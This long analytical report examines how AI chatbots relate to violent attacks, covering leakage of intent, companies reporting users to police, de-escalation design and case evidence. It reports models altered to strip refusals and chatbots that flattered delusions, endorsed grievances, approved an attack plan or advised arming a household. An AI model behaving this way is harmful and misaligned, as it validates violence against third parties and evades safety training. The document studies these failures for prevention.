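He can also download a model and run it on his own computer, where no company can ban him. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, and three in five failed. One complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough for a model to fail. Some of the models were copies that someone had altered to remove the tendency to refuse. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5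 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* reported that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after the alteration. Such a copy will answer almost anything, though a small model knows less and makes more mistakes than the large ones behind commercial chatbots.

Refusal may still be useful. The people who run these tests keep trying because getting an answer is their job, but a real user may stop because he is frightened, has second thoughts, or lives with someone who has noticed him behaving oddly. If missing knowledge and the effort required help keep people like Martin from acting, a refusal that delays him by an evening keeps those obstacles in place for that time. This could matter a great deal for someone undecided, though a determined attacker with a simple plan may lose only a few minutes.

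Nobody seems to have followed people after a refusal to see how many carried on elsewhere, so how often refusals stop someone is a guess. Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused often in the CCDH test, but the user was a simulated boy, so the test can't show whether a real one would have given up.

When a user moves elsewhere, the company also loses sight of him. It can review what he types into its own service but not what he types into a model on his laptop. A curt refusal or a sudden ban may push him to such a model, where nobody will see the next warning sign. That is a reason to refuse in a way that keeps him talking, but not to help him, since a company that answered his questions in order to keep watching would be helping him plan the attack it hoped to stop.

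## Leakage and what people confide to a chatbot

Many attackers tell someone what they intend to do. Threat assessors call this leakage. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) defines it as communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target. The message can be a remark, a letter, an internet post or a diary entry. O'Toole, a retired FBI behavioural scientist, had used the word more loosely in a 2000 study of school violence, where a student could also leak feelings and fantasies, even through doodles. The later definition is more precise because it requires intent, but it is harder to apply because a listener has to guess what the speaker intends.

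Leakage is easy to confuse with other things an angry person might say. Martin, the invented technician who blames the director for his dismissal, could say any of these:

| Type | Example | Relation to leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | He tells his sister that he is going to kill the director | |
| Direct threat | He emails the director that he is going to kill him | The message goes to the target |
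| Boast | He tells strangers in a bar that he could take on the whole management | He wants to impress them and plans nothing |
| Joke | He tells a friend he would kill for his old parking space | Neither of them takes it literally |
| Cry for help | He tells his doctor that he is frightened of what he might do to the director | He wants help, but he may also be leaking a real intent |
| Fiction | He writes a story about a technician who kills his boss | The intent belongs to a character |

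A listener can recognise a direct threat by whom it is addressed to, but the other distinctions depend on what Martin means. After a school shooting in Finland in 2007, a young man told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his own school and start shooting. She thought he was joking. The next year he killed ten people at his college in Kauhajoki.

Direct threats are rarer than leakage among attackers, but some people who make them go on to act. The National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011) lists five studies in which between 21 and 41 percent of people who had directly threatened a public figure later approached one, which is a step beyond a threat but not an attack.

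### How often attackers leak, and to whom

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed count. It covers 170 perpetrators of shootings that killed at least four people in a public place in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Seventy-nine of them, or 46.5 percent, had leaked an intent to do harm. Thirty-five had spoken specifically of a shooting, and the other 44 only of violence in general.

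Of the 79 attackers who leaked, 52 did so in person and only ten online. The listener was most often a co-worker or boss (15 cases) or a wife or girlfriend (14). Five attackers told a bartender or waitress, as many as told a mental health professional or the police. Young attackers leaked much more often than older ones. Eighteen of the 21 attackers aged 20 or younger leaked, as did 12 of the 13 who attacked a primary or secondary school.

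Other studies give higher figures, partly because they measure different things. Meloy and O'Toole collected the figures for school shootings and mass murderers, and Gill, Horgan and Deckert reported the figure for terrorists.

| Cases | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 37 American school shootings, studied by the Secret Service | At least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning it | 81% |
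| 30 adult mass murderers | The attacker leaked an intent to kill | 67% |
| 119 lone-actor terrorists | Family or friends knew of the specific intent | 64% |
| 34 adolescent mass murderers | The attacker made threatening statements, usually to third parties | 58% |

Peterson's figure may be too low, because her team used public records and would have missed remarks that no witness repeated to a reporter or the police. Her data also leave out plots that someone stopped after hearing about them, where leakage did the most good. But none of these figures shows how many people say similar things and never hurt anyone. Leakage did not distinguish the terrorist attackers from the nonviolent people of security concern with whom they were compared.

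Peterson and colleagues also tried to find out why attackers leak. Those who had been suicidal before the shooting had 3.7 times the odds of leaking, and those with a history of counselling had seven times the odds. The researchers conclude that leakage may be best understood as a cry for help. But the counselling result could also arise because a school or employer might send someone to a counsellor after he had talked about violence. The evidence against fame as a motive is also thin, because only 12 of the 170 had clearly sought it. *Errors in Table* (2022) corrects the original paper, which mistakenly printed a strong association between seeking fame and leaking.

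Meloy and O'Toole think people leak for many reasons, including excitement, a wish to frighten others, and anxiety about what they are about to do. They doubt that many leakers want to be stopped. This is compatible with Peterson's result, because a person can want relief from despair without wanting anyone to interfere with their plan.

### Why listeners stay silent

Weeks before Robert Kennedy's assassination in 1968, the assassin told a garbage collector what he was going to do, and the collector did nothing. Meloy and O'Toole call the untrained witness the "weak link", because people who hear something alarming often explain it away to manage their own anxiety. They decide it was a joke, that they misheard, or that they were too busy to do anything.

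People can also find it hard to act when several of them know about a planned attack. In experiments on the bystander effect, each witness to an emergency is less likely to help when others are present. The same may happen with a planned attack if everyone assumes that someone else has reported it. In 59 percent of the school shootings that the Secret Service studied, more than one person had known beforehand.

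Professionals stay silent too. In 1966 a student told a psychiatrist at the University of Texas that he had fantasised about shooting people from the campus tower, and five months later he did. The psychiatrist had taken no action, and said afterwards that other students often made similar references to violence. His reason was better than it seems in hindsight, because those other students did not carry out such an attack.

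Reporting a friend or relative also risks the relationship, perhaps over a single remark. Anonymous reporting systems reduce that risk, and Peterson and colleagues cite evidence that students report more when their school has such a system.

### Whether telling a machine counts

A chatbot has no friendship to protect by staying silent, but telling it about a planned attack may not count as leakage, since a person might never hear of it.

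Meloy and O'Toole's definition of leakage is broad enough to include messages to a chatbot. It covers diaries and "future means of social communication that are yet to be invented". Their main condition is that a professional could have discovered the message before the attack. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of research on people who kill their partners, sets a similar condition for the related term "leaking": someone who might disapprove must be able to observe the behaviour while there is still time to intervene. Amman and colleagues classify the Pittsburgh synagogue attacker's last post as leakage because an online audience can be a third party, but he posted it about a minute before he began shooting, which left almost no time to intervene.

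Under these conditions, whether a sentence counts as leakage can depend on where the user types it. If Martin types it into a service whose staff review flagged conversations, someone who disapproves could read it in time. If he types it into a model running on his own laptop, it is closer to a private diary entry.

Florida law makes it a felony to send a written threat of a mass shooting in a way that lets another person view it, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). In September 2026 a woman in Lee County allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Anthropic reported her, and she now faces a charge under that law. She says she uses AI like a diary. If she contests the charge, the court may have to decide whether a private chat meets the law's definition because a company employee might read it.

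### A new record or a lost confession

Suppose Martin tells a chatbot that he is going to kill the director. Without the chatbot he might have told nobody, in which case the chat adds a record of his intent. Or he might have told his sister the next day, but after telling the chatbot he no longer feels the need, so she doesn't hear what he intends to do.

More than half of the shooters Peterson studied had no known leakage, so chatbots could add records in many cases. The Windsor Castle attacker told his chatbot companion, Sarai, about a plan that, by his own account, he hid from nearly everyone else. But these records are useful only if someone reads them in time. The assessor who described half a dozen threat cases to Mother Jones said the chatbot conversations came to light only after investigations had begun for other reasons.

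Human review of the chats may not be enough either. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit over a man whose account OpenAI had deactivated after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The suit alleges that human reviewers restored the account the next day, although his chats named people he was targeting and one was titled "Violence list expansion". Police later arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

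The evidence that people confide in a chatbot instead of another person is mostly indirect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation can leave people feeling that they have talked about a problem enough. If that also applies to violent thoughts, a man who has told a chatbot everything may have less reason to tell his wife or a co-worker, the usual listeners in Peterson's cases. But the research did not concern violence, and regular users of the sycophantic chatbot did not see other people less.

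Some known cases suggest that confiding in a chatbot doesn't replace other leakage. The Pittsburgh stalker called ChatGPT his "best friend" but also raged on a public podcast about the women he was targeting, according to FindLaw's *DOJ Indicts Violent Stalker Allegedly Encouraged by ChatGPT*. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose chats OpenAI had flagged, also showed warning signs on social media. But these cases are a biased sample, because someone who told nobody but a chatbot would probably be discovered only after an attack.

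The arrival of the web offers a rough precedent. In Peterson's data, 30 of 69 shooters leaked between 1966 and 1998, and 49 of 101 did between 1999 and 2019, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So leakage did not noticeably fall after the web arrived. But the web mostly connected people with other people, and the data end before modern chatbots existed.

A better test would compare recent attackers who confided in a chatbot with those who didn't, and ask their relatives and friends what they had heard. The results would still be hard to interpret, because lonely people may use chatbots more and have fewer friends to tell. As a simpler first step, police could record whether anyone else already knew each time a company reports a user.

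Both hypotheses could be true of the same person. Martin's chat could create a record at the company and also leave his sister knowing nothing. Whether that makes an attack more or less likely depends on whether his sister or the company would have acted. His sister knows him and can go to see him, but she may make excuses for him. A company reviewer who has never met him has no reason to protect him, but may find other reasons to do nothing. A threat assessor in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that company staff can worry about a user, document the worry and then "talk themselves out of it".

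### A referral in Florida

In 2026 a chat record led to an arrest in Palm Beach County, Florida. A 25-year-old financial analyst began writing to ChatGPT in March about a girlfriend who had recently left him after six months. The messages soon turned from the breakup to kidnapping, raping and killing her, according to court documents reported by the Palm Beach Post and summarised in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026). He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month and described killing himself afterwards.

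OpenAI alerted the FBI to a Florida man who had described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, and in May federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages. By then he was also threatening her family, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by USA Today. The deputy who reviewed the logs had only the man's side of the conversation, but thought the messages showed rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts", according to a Palm Beach Post report quoted in Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*.

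Deputies went to check that the woman was safe. She had no access to the chats, but he had been sending her threats of sexual assault from a series of app-generated phone numbers, and she had kept screenshots. She told investigators that she hadn't reported him because she still had feelings for him and hoped he would not go further. Detectives connected the chats with the anonymous messages on her phone and concluded that he was a credible threat.

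They arrested him that month. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a communication device, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to all three under a deal the woman had approved. The judge withheld a felony conviction and gave him eight years of probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. He must also complete a programme for abusers, have a mental health evaluation, and stay away from her and from weapons.

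His lawyer called the events a "difficult mental health episode" and said that he owned no guns and was not a violent person. Lopez reports that he had sent the woman pictures of guns, but that doesn't disprove the lawyer's statement, since he could have found the pictures online. The guilty plea establishes that he stalked and threatened her, but not that he would have killed her.

The chats added evidence of how far his thinking had gone. The woman's phone already held enough to worry the police, but nobody had shown it to them. OpenAI's report may have mattered mainly because she had not told the police herself.

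The case offers less evidence on whether people confide in a chatbot instead of another person. Writing to ChatGPT didn't stop him from threatening her directly, but the court papers described in the press don't establish whether he would otherwise have confided in a friend. The deputy also didn't have ChatGPT's replies, and so couldn't tell whether they had calmed or encouraged him.

### What users may do once they know

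The Lee County woman seems not to have expected anyone to read her messages. According to the arrest report, as described in Constantin (2026), *'You are never truly anonymous'*, Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, one of which mentioned a new gun, and human reviewers reported them. The sheriff used the arrest to warn the public that users are "never truly anonymous". According to the headline of Downing (2026), *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, this was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. As more users hear about such arrests, some will probably change what they write.

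Some may say nothing. These could include people who were only venting and now fear arrest, and people with real thoughts of violence who had wanted help. Peterson and colleagues warn that an inappropriate response to leakage will deter future leakage. Their study did not test this, but it is plausible, and therapists have long had a similar worry about laws that require them to warn potential victims.

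Others may use coded language. In research that Meloy and O'Toole review, one adult mass murderer had said only, "I'm going hunting." A friend who knew about his grievance might have understood, but an automated classifier could easily take the remark literally. Coded language can also make the chatbot less helpful to the user. If it doesn't detect that he is talking about killing someone, it can't offer him comfort about it and may give him useless answers, so in a long conversation he might end up explaining what he means.

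A more careful user, or one whom a chatbot has refused, could switch to an open-weight model run at home. He would need a suitable computer and some patience, which are small obstacles for someone who has been planning for months. Police might then not see his messages until after an attack.

Some attackers were this careful before chatbots existed. Amman and colleagues write that the Pittsburgh synagogue attacker, who was concerned about secrecy, avoided stating explicit violent intentions online until his final post. Someone like him would probably never have confided in a chatbot whose company reviews conversations. Publicity about monitoring is more likely to change the behaviour of less careful people, such as the Palm Beach analyst, who are the people companies can currently catch.

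Companies could look for this effect by comparing how often users made explicit threats before and after the two Florida cases became news, in mid-August and at the end of September 2026. If threats became less frequent, the companies could not tell whether those users had stopped talking about violence or had switched to a model they run at home.

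## Despair, last resort and talking someone down

Martin, the invented technician, keeps writing to his chatbot despite the news about arrests. One evening he loses his appeal against dismissal. He gives his dog to a neighbour, then writes that he has nothing left and that it will all be over on Friday. He could mean that he will kill the director, himself, or both.

A threat assessor would suspect last resort, the state in which a person believes that violence is the only option left and that the time to act is now. Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, divide it into a "violent action imperative" and a "time imperative". Martin has thought for months that the director deserves to be hurt, but now he feels that he has to do it and has a date for it.

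The assessor would also look for an energy burst, which is a late increase in activity related to the target, such as several trips past the director's office in one week.

The study that linked both signs to terrorist attackers compared only 33 attackers with 23 nonviolent people of security concern. A later analysis of the same people found that warning behaviours tended to occur together in the attackers but not in the nonviolent group. So Martin giving away his dog means little by itself. Amman and colleagues write that practitioners see high or imminent risk when last resort and energy burst appear alongside pathway behaviour and identification.

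An attacker can show signs of last resort without seeming to despair. Amman and colleagues found such signs in the Pittsburgh synagogue attacker, even though he told a clinician that he had enjoyed the free time after losing his job and could live on his savings. He liked his chosen date partly because he expected to be dead or in custody before the next month's rent was due.

### How many attackers were suicidal

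Most of the numbers come from American mass shootings. Peterson and colleagues coded 168 shooters in their database for suicidality. Fifty-three had been suicidal before the shooting, another 68 intended to die in it, and 47 fit neither group. CNA's 2024 review gives figures from a larger version of the same database and from a Secret Service study of school shooters. Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and Martaindale (2026), in *Cumulative and co-occurring strains among mass public shooting perpetrators*, used a separate dataset and a much broader category.

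| Attackers | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 168 mass shooters, 1966–2019 | Suicidal beforehand, or intended to die in the attack | 72% |
| 197 mass shooters over about 60 years | History of suicidality, or intended to die in the attack | 70% |
| School shooters, 1974–2000 | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour before the attack | At least 78% |
| 175 mass shooters, 1999–2024 | Any psychiatric concern, including suicidality, a diagnosis or past treatment | 64.6% |

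Peterson's team treated missing information as a "no", so its figure may be too low. But whether an attacker who died intended to die is partly a guess based on how the attack ended.

The pattern is less clear for terrorists. CNA cites a 2017 study of far-right and jihadist attackers in the United States, which found that those who carried out suicide attacks were no more likely than the others to have previously attempted suicide. The study compared attackers only with each other, so it doesn't show whether terrorists in general are more suicidal than the public.

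Very few suicidal people are dangerous to anyone else. Peterson's database lists 121 shooters over 54 years who were suicidal or meant to die, about two a year. Millions of Americans think seriously about suicide every year. The database leaves out attacks with fewer than four deaths, but even if the true number of suicidal attackers were a hundred times higher, a suicidal person picked at random would almost certainly be harmless to others. A chatbot that treated every mention of suicide as a possible threat to others would insult people who need help and teach them to keep quiet.

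Suicidality is also related to leakage. Of the shooters who had been suicidal beforehand, 66 percent had told someone they intended to do harm, compared with 43 percent of those who intended to die in the attack and 32 percent of those in neither group. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, only earlier suicidality still had a clear association with leaking, and the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero. This could mean that people talk while they are undecided and go quiet once they have decided to die. If so, the best time to reach someone like Martin was probably some weeks before he named a day.

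### Why the overlap matters

The usual deterrents, such as prison or the loss of a career, don't work well on someone who expects to die within days. But many suicidal people are ambivalent, and suicide prevention consists largely of finding the part of the person that wants to live and keeping them safe until the crisis eases. If an attacker's plan includes his own death, he may be ambivalent too, and a helper may be able to appeal to the part of him that wants to live.

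Schools and employers often respond to leakage by expelling or dismissing the person, or by calling for criminal charges. Peterson and colleagues argue that if the leak was a cry for help, charges may only make the crisis worse. An expulsion also adds to the strains the person may already have. In Schildkraut's study, half of the shooters had job troubles, a third had troubles at school, and the median shooter had four separate strains in his life. The study has no comparison group, though, and many harmless people also have four strains in their lives.

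The analogy has a limit. A crisis counsellor can often let a suicidal caller decide what happens next, because the caller's own life is at stake. But the director has no say in Martin's conversation, and his safety can't depend on whether Martin feels ready to accept help.

### Attacks that did not happen

Research on averted attacks mostly explains how plots were discovered rather than why people abandon them. Guldimann and Meloy describe a comparison of 67 lone-actor terrorists who carried out their attacks with 44 whom police stopped. Planning or preparation was detectable in 93 percent of the stopped plots and 72 percent of the completed ones. The successful attackers were more likely never to have had a lasting sexual relationship, and Guldimann and Meloy suggest that a partner might have noticed the plan and disrupted it. All 44 stopped plots ended in a conviction, so the study could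 not include anyone who abandoned a plan without telling anyone about it.

Evidence about people who turned back on their own consists of individual stories. The Windsor Castle attacker remembered what his chatbot companion had said about living, but he surrendered only when a police officer challenged him, so it is hard to know how much effect the words would have had alone.

The Pittsburgh attacker postponed his attack by a week because he found that children would be at the synagogue on the date he had planned, and he thought killing them would put people off his cause. So even a man who had been planning for six months would wait if he had a reason that mattered to him. The delay made no difference because nobody knew about it. If a chatbot persuades someone to put off an attack, the delay helps only if another person uses the time to intervene.

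### A reply to Martin

A chatbot's de-escalating reply to Martin's message about Friday would follow five steps adapted from suicide prevention, probably over several short messages.

The chatbot can start by acknowledging the feeling, telling him that losing the appeal after fourteen months must be crushing. It should not add that the director ruined his life, because that would endorse his choice of target as well as his pain. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes similar training for users who mention harming themselves, in which ChatGPT acknowledges the feeling and steers the person towards help. Combining sympathy with discouragement is harder when the thoughts are violent, and the chatbots in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied often sympathised without discouraging the violence.

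Then it asks him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself and whether he is thinking of killing the director. It asks both because either could be true, and he could avoid answering if it only asked how he was feeling. Counsellors routinely ask about suicide in plain words, and research has not found that the question plants the idea. Researchers know less about the effect of asking about murder, but Martin has already named a day, so the question is unlikely to give him the idea.

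The next step is to slow him down by questioning the "time imperative." The chatbot can ask why it has to be Friday, and whether he could hold off until he has talked to someone. He doesn't have to forgive anybody to do that. Arguing about whether the director deserves it would take all night and might harden his view. The chat shouldn't go on for hours in any case, because OpenAI admitted in the same 2025 post that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

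The chatbot should also try to put distance between Martin and any means of hurting someone. There is good evidence that this helps prevent suicide, because many suicidal crises pass and people often don't switch to another method. The chatbot doesn't need to know what he has, and shouldn't discuss it. It can ask him to hand over anything he has to someone else tonight, or to stay somewhere away from it, but it can't check whether he does. The intent of someone who has prepared an attack for months may also be less likely to pass than a sudden suicidal crisis.

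Finally, the chatbot brings in another person, in Martin's case his sister. It could offer to draft a text asking her to come over. The text should mention the director as well as Martin's despair, or she may think she only has to keep him company. In 2025 OpenAI was considering one-click messages to emergency contacts with suggested wording, and an option for users to let ChatGPT contact a chosen person in severe cases. Another reason to involve someone is that a private exchange with a chatbot may lack the correction other people provide, according to *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), ISD's study of chatbots and extremism.

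### If he is angry and not sad

Now suppose Martin has no wish to die. He is sleeping well, he is furious, and he writes that on Friday the director will finally get what he has coming. More than a quarter of the shooters in Peterson's data, 47 people, were neither suicidal beforehand nor intending to die, and this group was the least likely to have told anyone.

Several of the steps work badly on him. A suicide hotline would seem absurd or insulting to him. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that in the CCDH's test of ten chatbots, Claude often added crisis-line details when it refused a violent request. This Martin would probably scroll past them. Acknowledging his feeling is also riskier, because his anger already has a target. "You have every right to be furious with him" is close to agreement, and even one agreeable conversation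 can leave people more convinced that they are in the right.

Asking him directly what he means still works, perhaps better than before, since an angry man may be quite willing to answer. If he was only venting, he can say so. Slowing him down is less promising if he has been planning for months, because he will still be angry long after a burst of temper would have faded.

He does have a future he wants to keep, so the chatbot can talk about prison, his sister and the job he might still get. These would have meant little to a man who expected to die. The chatbot can also offer him another way to fight, one that doesn't require him to stop being angry. If he thinks the appeal panel ignored evidence, it can suggest that he ask an employment lawyer whether he has a case.

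This can work only if he is still willing to argue. Guldimann and Meloy describe a change in some extremists in which "argument ceases, and preaching begins", and anger gives way to contempt and then disgust. A user at that point may treat every question as proof that the chatbot is against him. The conversation is then unlikely to do much beyond showing a human reviewer how serious the situation is.

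### Tools under development

ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup hired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already directs chatbot users at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder to human-run services. When a company's system detects a possible crisis, ThroughLine matches the user with a service from a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reported in April that the firm wanted to cover violent extremism too and was in talks with the Christchurch Call about expert guidance.

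The planned tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. It was in testing, with no release date and no published results. The founder, Elliot Taylor, had not decided whether it would alert the authorities, and said that the design of any such feature would have to account for the risk that an alert could make the person more dangerous. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher in Queensland, thought the idea was good but told Reuters that its success may depend on the follow-up and on the services people are referred to. A helpline volunteer trained to deal with eating disorders may not know how to help Martin.

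Elevate, a benchmark the Christchurch Call Foundation built with Digital Public Square, tests the chatbot's side of the conversation. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes the method. The team writes messages that a vulnerable user might send, lets a simulated user and a chatbot talk for many turns, and scores the whole conversation. A panel that includes people who work with those leaving violent extremism checks that the scenarios are realistic. The method improves on tests that send one alarming question and record whether the model refuses.

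Even so, a good score can't show that a real user would have calmed down. The benchmark's basic requirement, Rice told Jankowicz, is that a chatbot avoid escalating the user ideologically. Martin has no ideology, so a model could pass every scenario and still handle him badly.

Older programmes offer some experience but not much proof that they work. In 2016 Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google's parent company, ran a pilot that showed advertisements to people searching for Islamic State material and led them to videos rebutting it. The pilot measured clicks and viewing time, which don't show whether anyone gave up on violence. Exit programmes, in which social workers and former extremists help people leave a movement, have run in Germany and Scandinavia for decades. Few evaluations of these programmes have had a control group, and the clients have usually agreed to take part. There seem to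 be no published trials of whether people act on a chatbot's referral.

### Ending the conversation or keeping it open

Companies still have to decide what to do about Martin tonight, and Taylor argues strongly against cutting him off. He told Reuters that people in distress tell chatbots things they would be too embarrassed to tell a person. If the chatbot then shuts down the conversation, "no one knows that happened", and the user may still have no support. Taylor thinks governments could increase the danger by pressing platforms to cut off such users.

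Taylor has an interest in the answer because his firm sells the alternative. He also overstates one point, since a company that bans someone after human review does know what happened. But it loses everything the person would have written afterwards, which for Martin includes the days between now and Friday. The people around him learn nothing unless the company tells them, and OpenAI told no authorities when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account. Reuters also cites a New York University study which found that heavier moderation had moved militant sympathisers to less regulated services such as Telegram. But that study was about extremists on social media, and a lonely man banned from a chatbot might stop instead of moving to another service.

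The argument for ending the conversation is that the chatbot may be helping to sustain the plan. Some services would make things worse. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes ISD tests in which a chatbot from the far-right-friendly platform Gab told a user worried about migrant crime to arm his household. The companion app Nomi began by defending feminism to a hostile user and gave up after ten exchanges. A chatbot that gives in that quickly on feminism might also come to agree with Martin about Friday. Keeping him talking helps only if the model can hold its position for as long as he argues.

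A company could limit what the chatbot does without cutting the user off. It could stop answering anything about the director, switch off any persona and the memory of months of agreement, and leave open a plain channel that responds to distress. Once he names a day, a trained person should take over the conversation. That would be expensive, and many of the people it reached would turn out to be harmless, but it avoids relying on the model when a mistake would do the most harm.

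If a company can't provide a person, and has reason to think its model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, ending the chat may be safer for the director. But an automatic notice that Martin has broken the terms of service would be one more rejection on the night he lost his appeal. The company could instead use the final message to explain plainly why the chat is ending, ask him to call his sister, and give him the number of someone who will answer.

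## Whether chatbots speed up violence or only record it

Suppose nobody reaches Martin, the invented technician, and he attacks the director on Friday. Police then find months of chatbot conversations on his laptop. The conversations alone wouldn't show that the chatbot had made any difference, however damning they looked.

### Four relations between a chatbot and an attack

The chatbot may have accelerated the violence by making the attack more likely, earlier or deadlier. It may have given practical help that changed nothing, such as describing an entrance Martin had used for years. It may have replaced a search engine or forum where he would have found the same thing the same evening. Or it may only have recorded what he wrote, because he used it as a diary and its replies didn't affect what he did.

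To tell these apart, we have to ask what Martin would have done without the chatbot. If he would have attacked later, hurt fewer people or never attacked, the chatbot accelerated the violence. If he would have found the same fact elsewhere and still attacked on Friday, the chatbot was a substitute for another source. If he would have gone ahead without the fact, the help changed nothing. If he would have attacked months earlier, the chatbot slowed him down.

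The answer depends on what would have taken the chatbot's place, as Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* In one experiment he cites, people felt less lonely after talking to GPT-3 for 15 minutes or to a stranger online, but not after watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Without a chatbot, Martin might have turned to his sister, who would have worried about him, or to a forum where strangers admire killers. The chatbot could be worse for him than his sister but better than the forum.

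A company deciding how to train its model needs to compare it with a chatbot that behaves better, rather than with a search engine. ChatGPT's last answer to the suspect in the Florida State University shooting may have had much the same effect as a search result, but a chatbot that took account of his earlier messages might have given him a reason to stop.

### The evidence in each case

In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) distinguishes between AI as an instrument, which an attacker uses to carry out a plan he already has, and AI as an environment, which shapes his grievance or intent. He considers AI mainly an instrument in several of the recent cases, and Tumbler Ridge the clearest example of AI as an environment. This distinction doesn't settle whether chatbots speed up violence, because a chatbot used only as an instrument can still make an attack deadlier, and one that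 acts as an environment may not change the person much.

| Case | Best evidence for acceleration | Best evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | The companion approved the plan and an earlier date | He had already chosen his target and bought the weapon, and the companion's objection helped to stop him |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | He asked about explosives, a subject on which an amateur needs help | He was a Special Forces soldier, according to Varga, and OpenAI says the information was public |
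| Florida State University, April 2025 | He asked how to operate the weapon about three minutes before the shooting | A search engine could have told him almost as quickly |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | He used ChatGPT for months and made hundreds of queries | A stabbing takes little technical knowledge |
| Connecticut, August 2025 | ChatGPT allegedly endorsed his delusion about his mother | He had a long history of psychological trouble |
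| Miami airport, September 2025 | He had no known grievance related to the target before he used Gemini | He reportedly kept steering the chat back to the fiction, and he attacked nobody |
| Pittsburgh stalking | He said ChatGPT had encouraged him | He had a motive to shift the blame, and his lawyer said he had bipolar disorder |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT sympathised with the attacker's grievances for months | The attacker had earlier been in hospital involuntarily and had come to police attention, Mother Jones reports |
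| Palm Beach stalking, 2026 | His messages to ChatGPT soon moved from a breakup to murder | He also threatened the woman directly, and ChatGPT's replies are not public |

The Windsor case has the best evidence of acceleration, because a judge and several psychiatrists examined it, but that evidence covers only the man's commitment and timing. If the allegations in the Miami case are true, the chatbot played a larger role there. An article in The New Republic argues that chatbots like that one can start radicalisation as well as assist it, but the article relies on the family's unproven allegations.

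Substitution is enough to explain the technical questions in Florida and Pirkkala, unless the answers also made the attackers more confident. In Palm Beach, the public evidence supports only the claim that ChatGPT recorded the man's thoughts. The chatbots' replies are the most useful evidence for judging whether they sped up the violence, but in several of these cases the public has seen few or none of them.

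### What threat assessors see

Mother Jones interviewed five threat assessment leaders in the United States and Canada. One of them, Andrea Ringrose, calls the pattern in recent cases "facilitated fixation". She describes vulnerable people who want validation for their feelings and now have a tool that also helps them plan. The assessor who described half a dozen recent cases said chatbots gather details from a person and mirror them back, and can be "really good at the care and feeding of a delusion".

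Both accounts describe acceleration, and they fit the experiments on sycophancy and the troubled conversations that Moore and colleagues collected. Another leading practitioner cautioned that individual cases don't necessarily prove the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences. That is true, but a chatbot could speed up violence without being the only cause, and even as one of five influences it could determine whether someone attacks.

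An assessor's testimony is stronger evidence than a chat log alone, because interviews may show whether the fixation began before the chatbot use. Experienced assessors can also compare the case with similar ones from before chatbots. But the cases are confidential, so outsiders can't check them, and half a dozen is a small sample.

The larger problem is selection bias, because assessors see only people who have already alarmed someone, as in the half-dozen cases. If a chatbot calms a man down before anyone notices him, no assessor opens a file on him. The files would therefore contain disturbing conversations whether chatbots made violence more or less common.

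The number of such files would also rise because more people use chatbots. A 2026 Pew survey found that around half of American adults use them, and a quarter do so almost daily, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report prepared for Virginia's legislature. If attackers used chatbots at the same rate as other adults, about half would have a chatbot history even if chatbots had no effect on violence. Selection can also hide cases. The assessor with the half-dozen cases thinks others go unnoticed because most employers "don't even know to look for them".

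### The older dispute about the internet

Researchers have already debated much the same question about the internet. In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), Gill, Corner and colleagues used news reports, court papers and other public sources to study 223 people who had been convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom or had died carrying out an attack there. Fifty-four percent had used the internet to learn about some aspect of their plans. Among cases since 2012 the share was 76 percent, although the yearly number of offenders had not risen substantially. Gill and Corner had found a similar pattern in an earlier study of lone-actor terrorists, and concluded that the internet had changed how they learned and communicated without increasing their number.

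This is a good reason to expect a lot of substitution with chatbots too. It is weaker evidence that the internet had no effect on violence, since better policing could have kept violence down while the internet pushed it up. The sample also includes nobody who watched the same videos and did nothing.

The order of events was often missing as well. Fourteen percent of the offenders seem to have chosen violence after seeing something online. One, a woman who stabbed a member of Parliament in 2010, told police that a particular video had made her understand she had to fight. For most of the others, Gill and colleagues couldn't establish how soon the decision followed, or whether what the person saw was their first extremist material.

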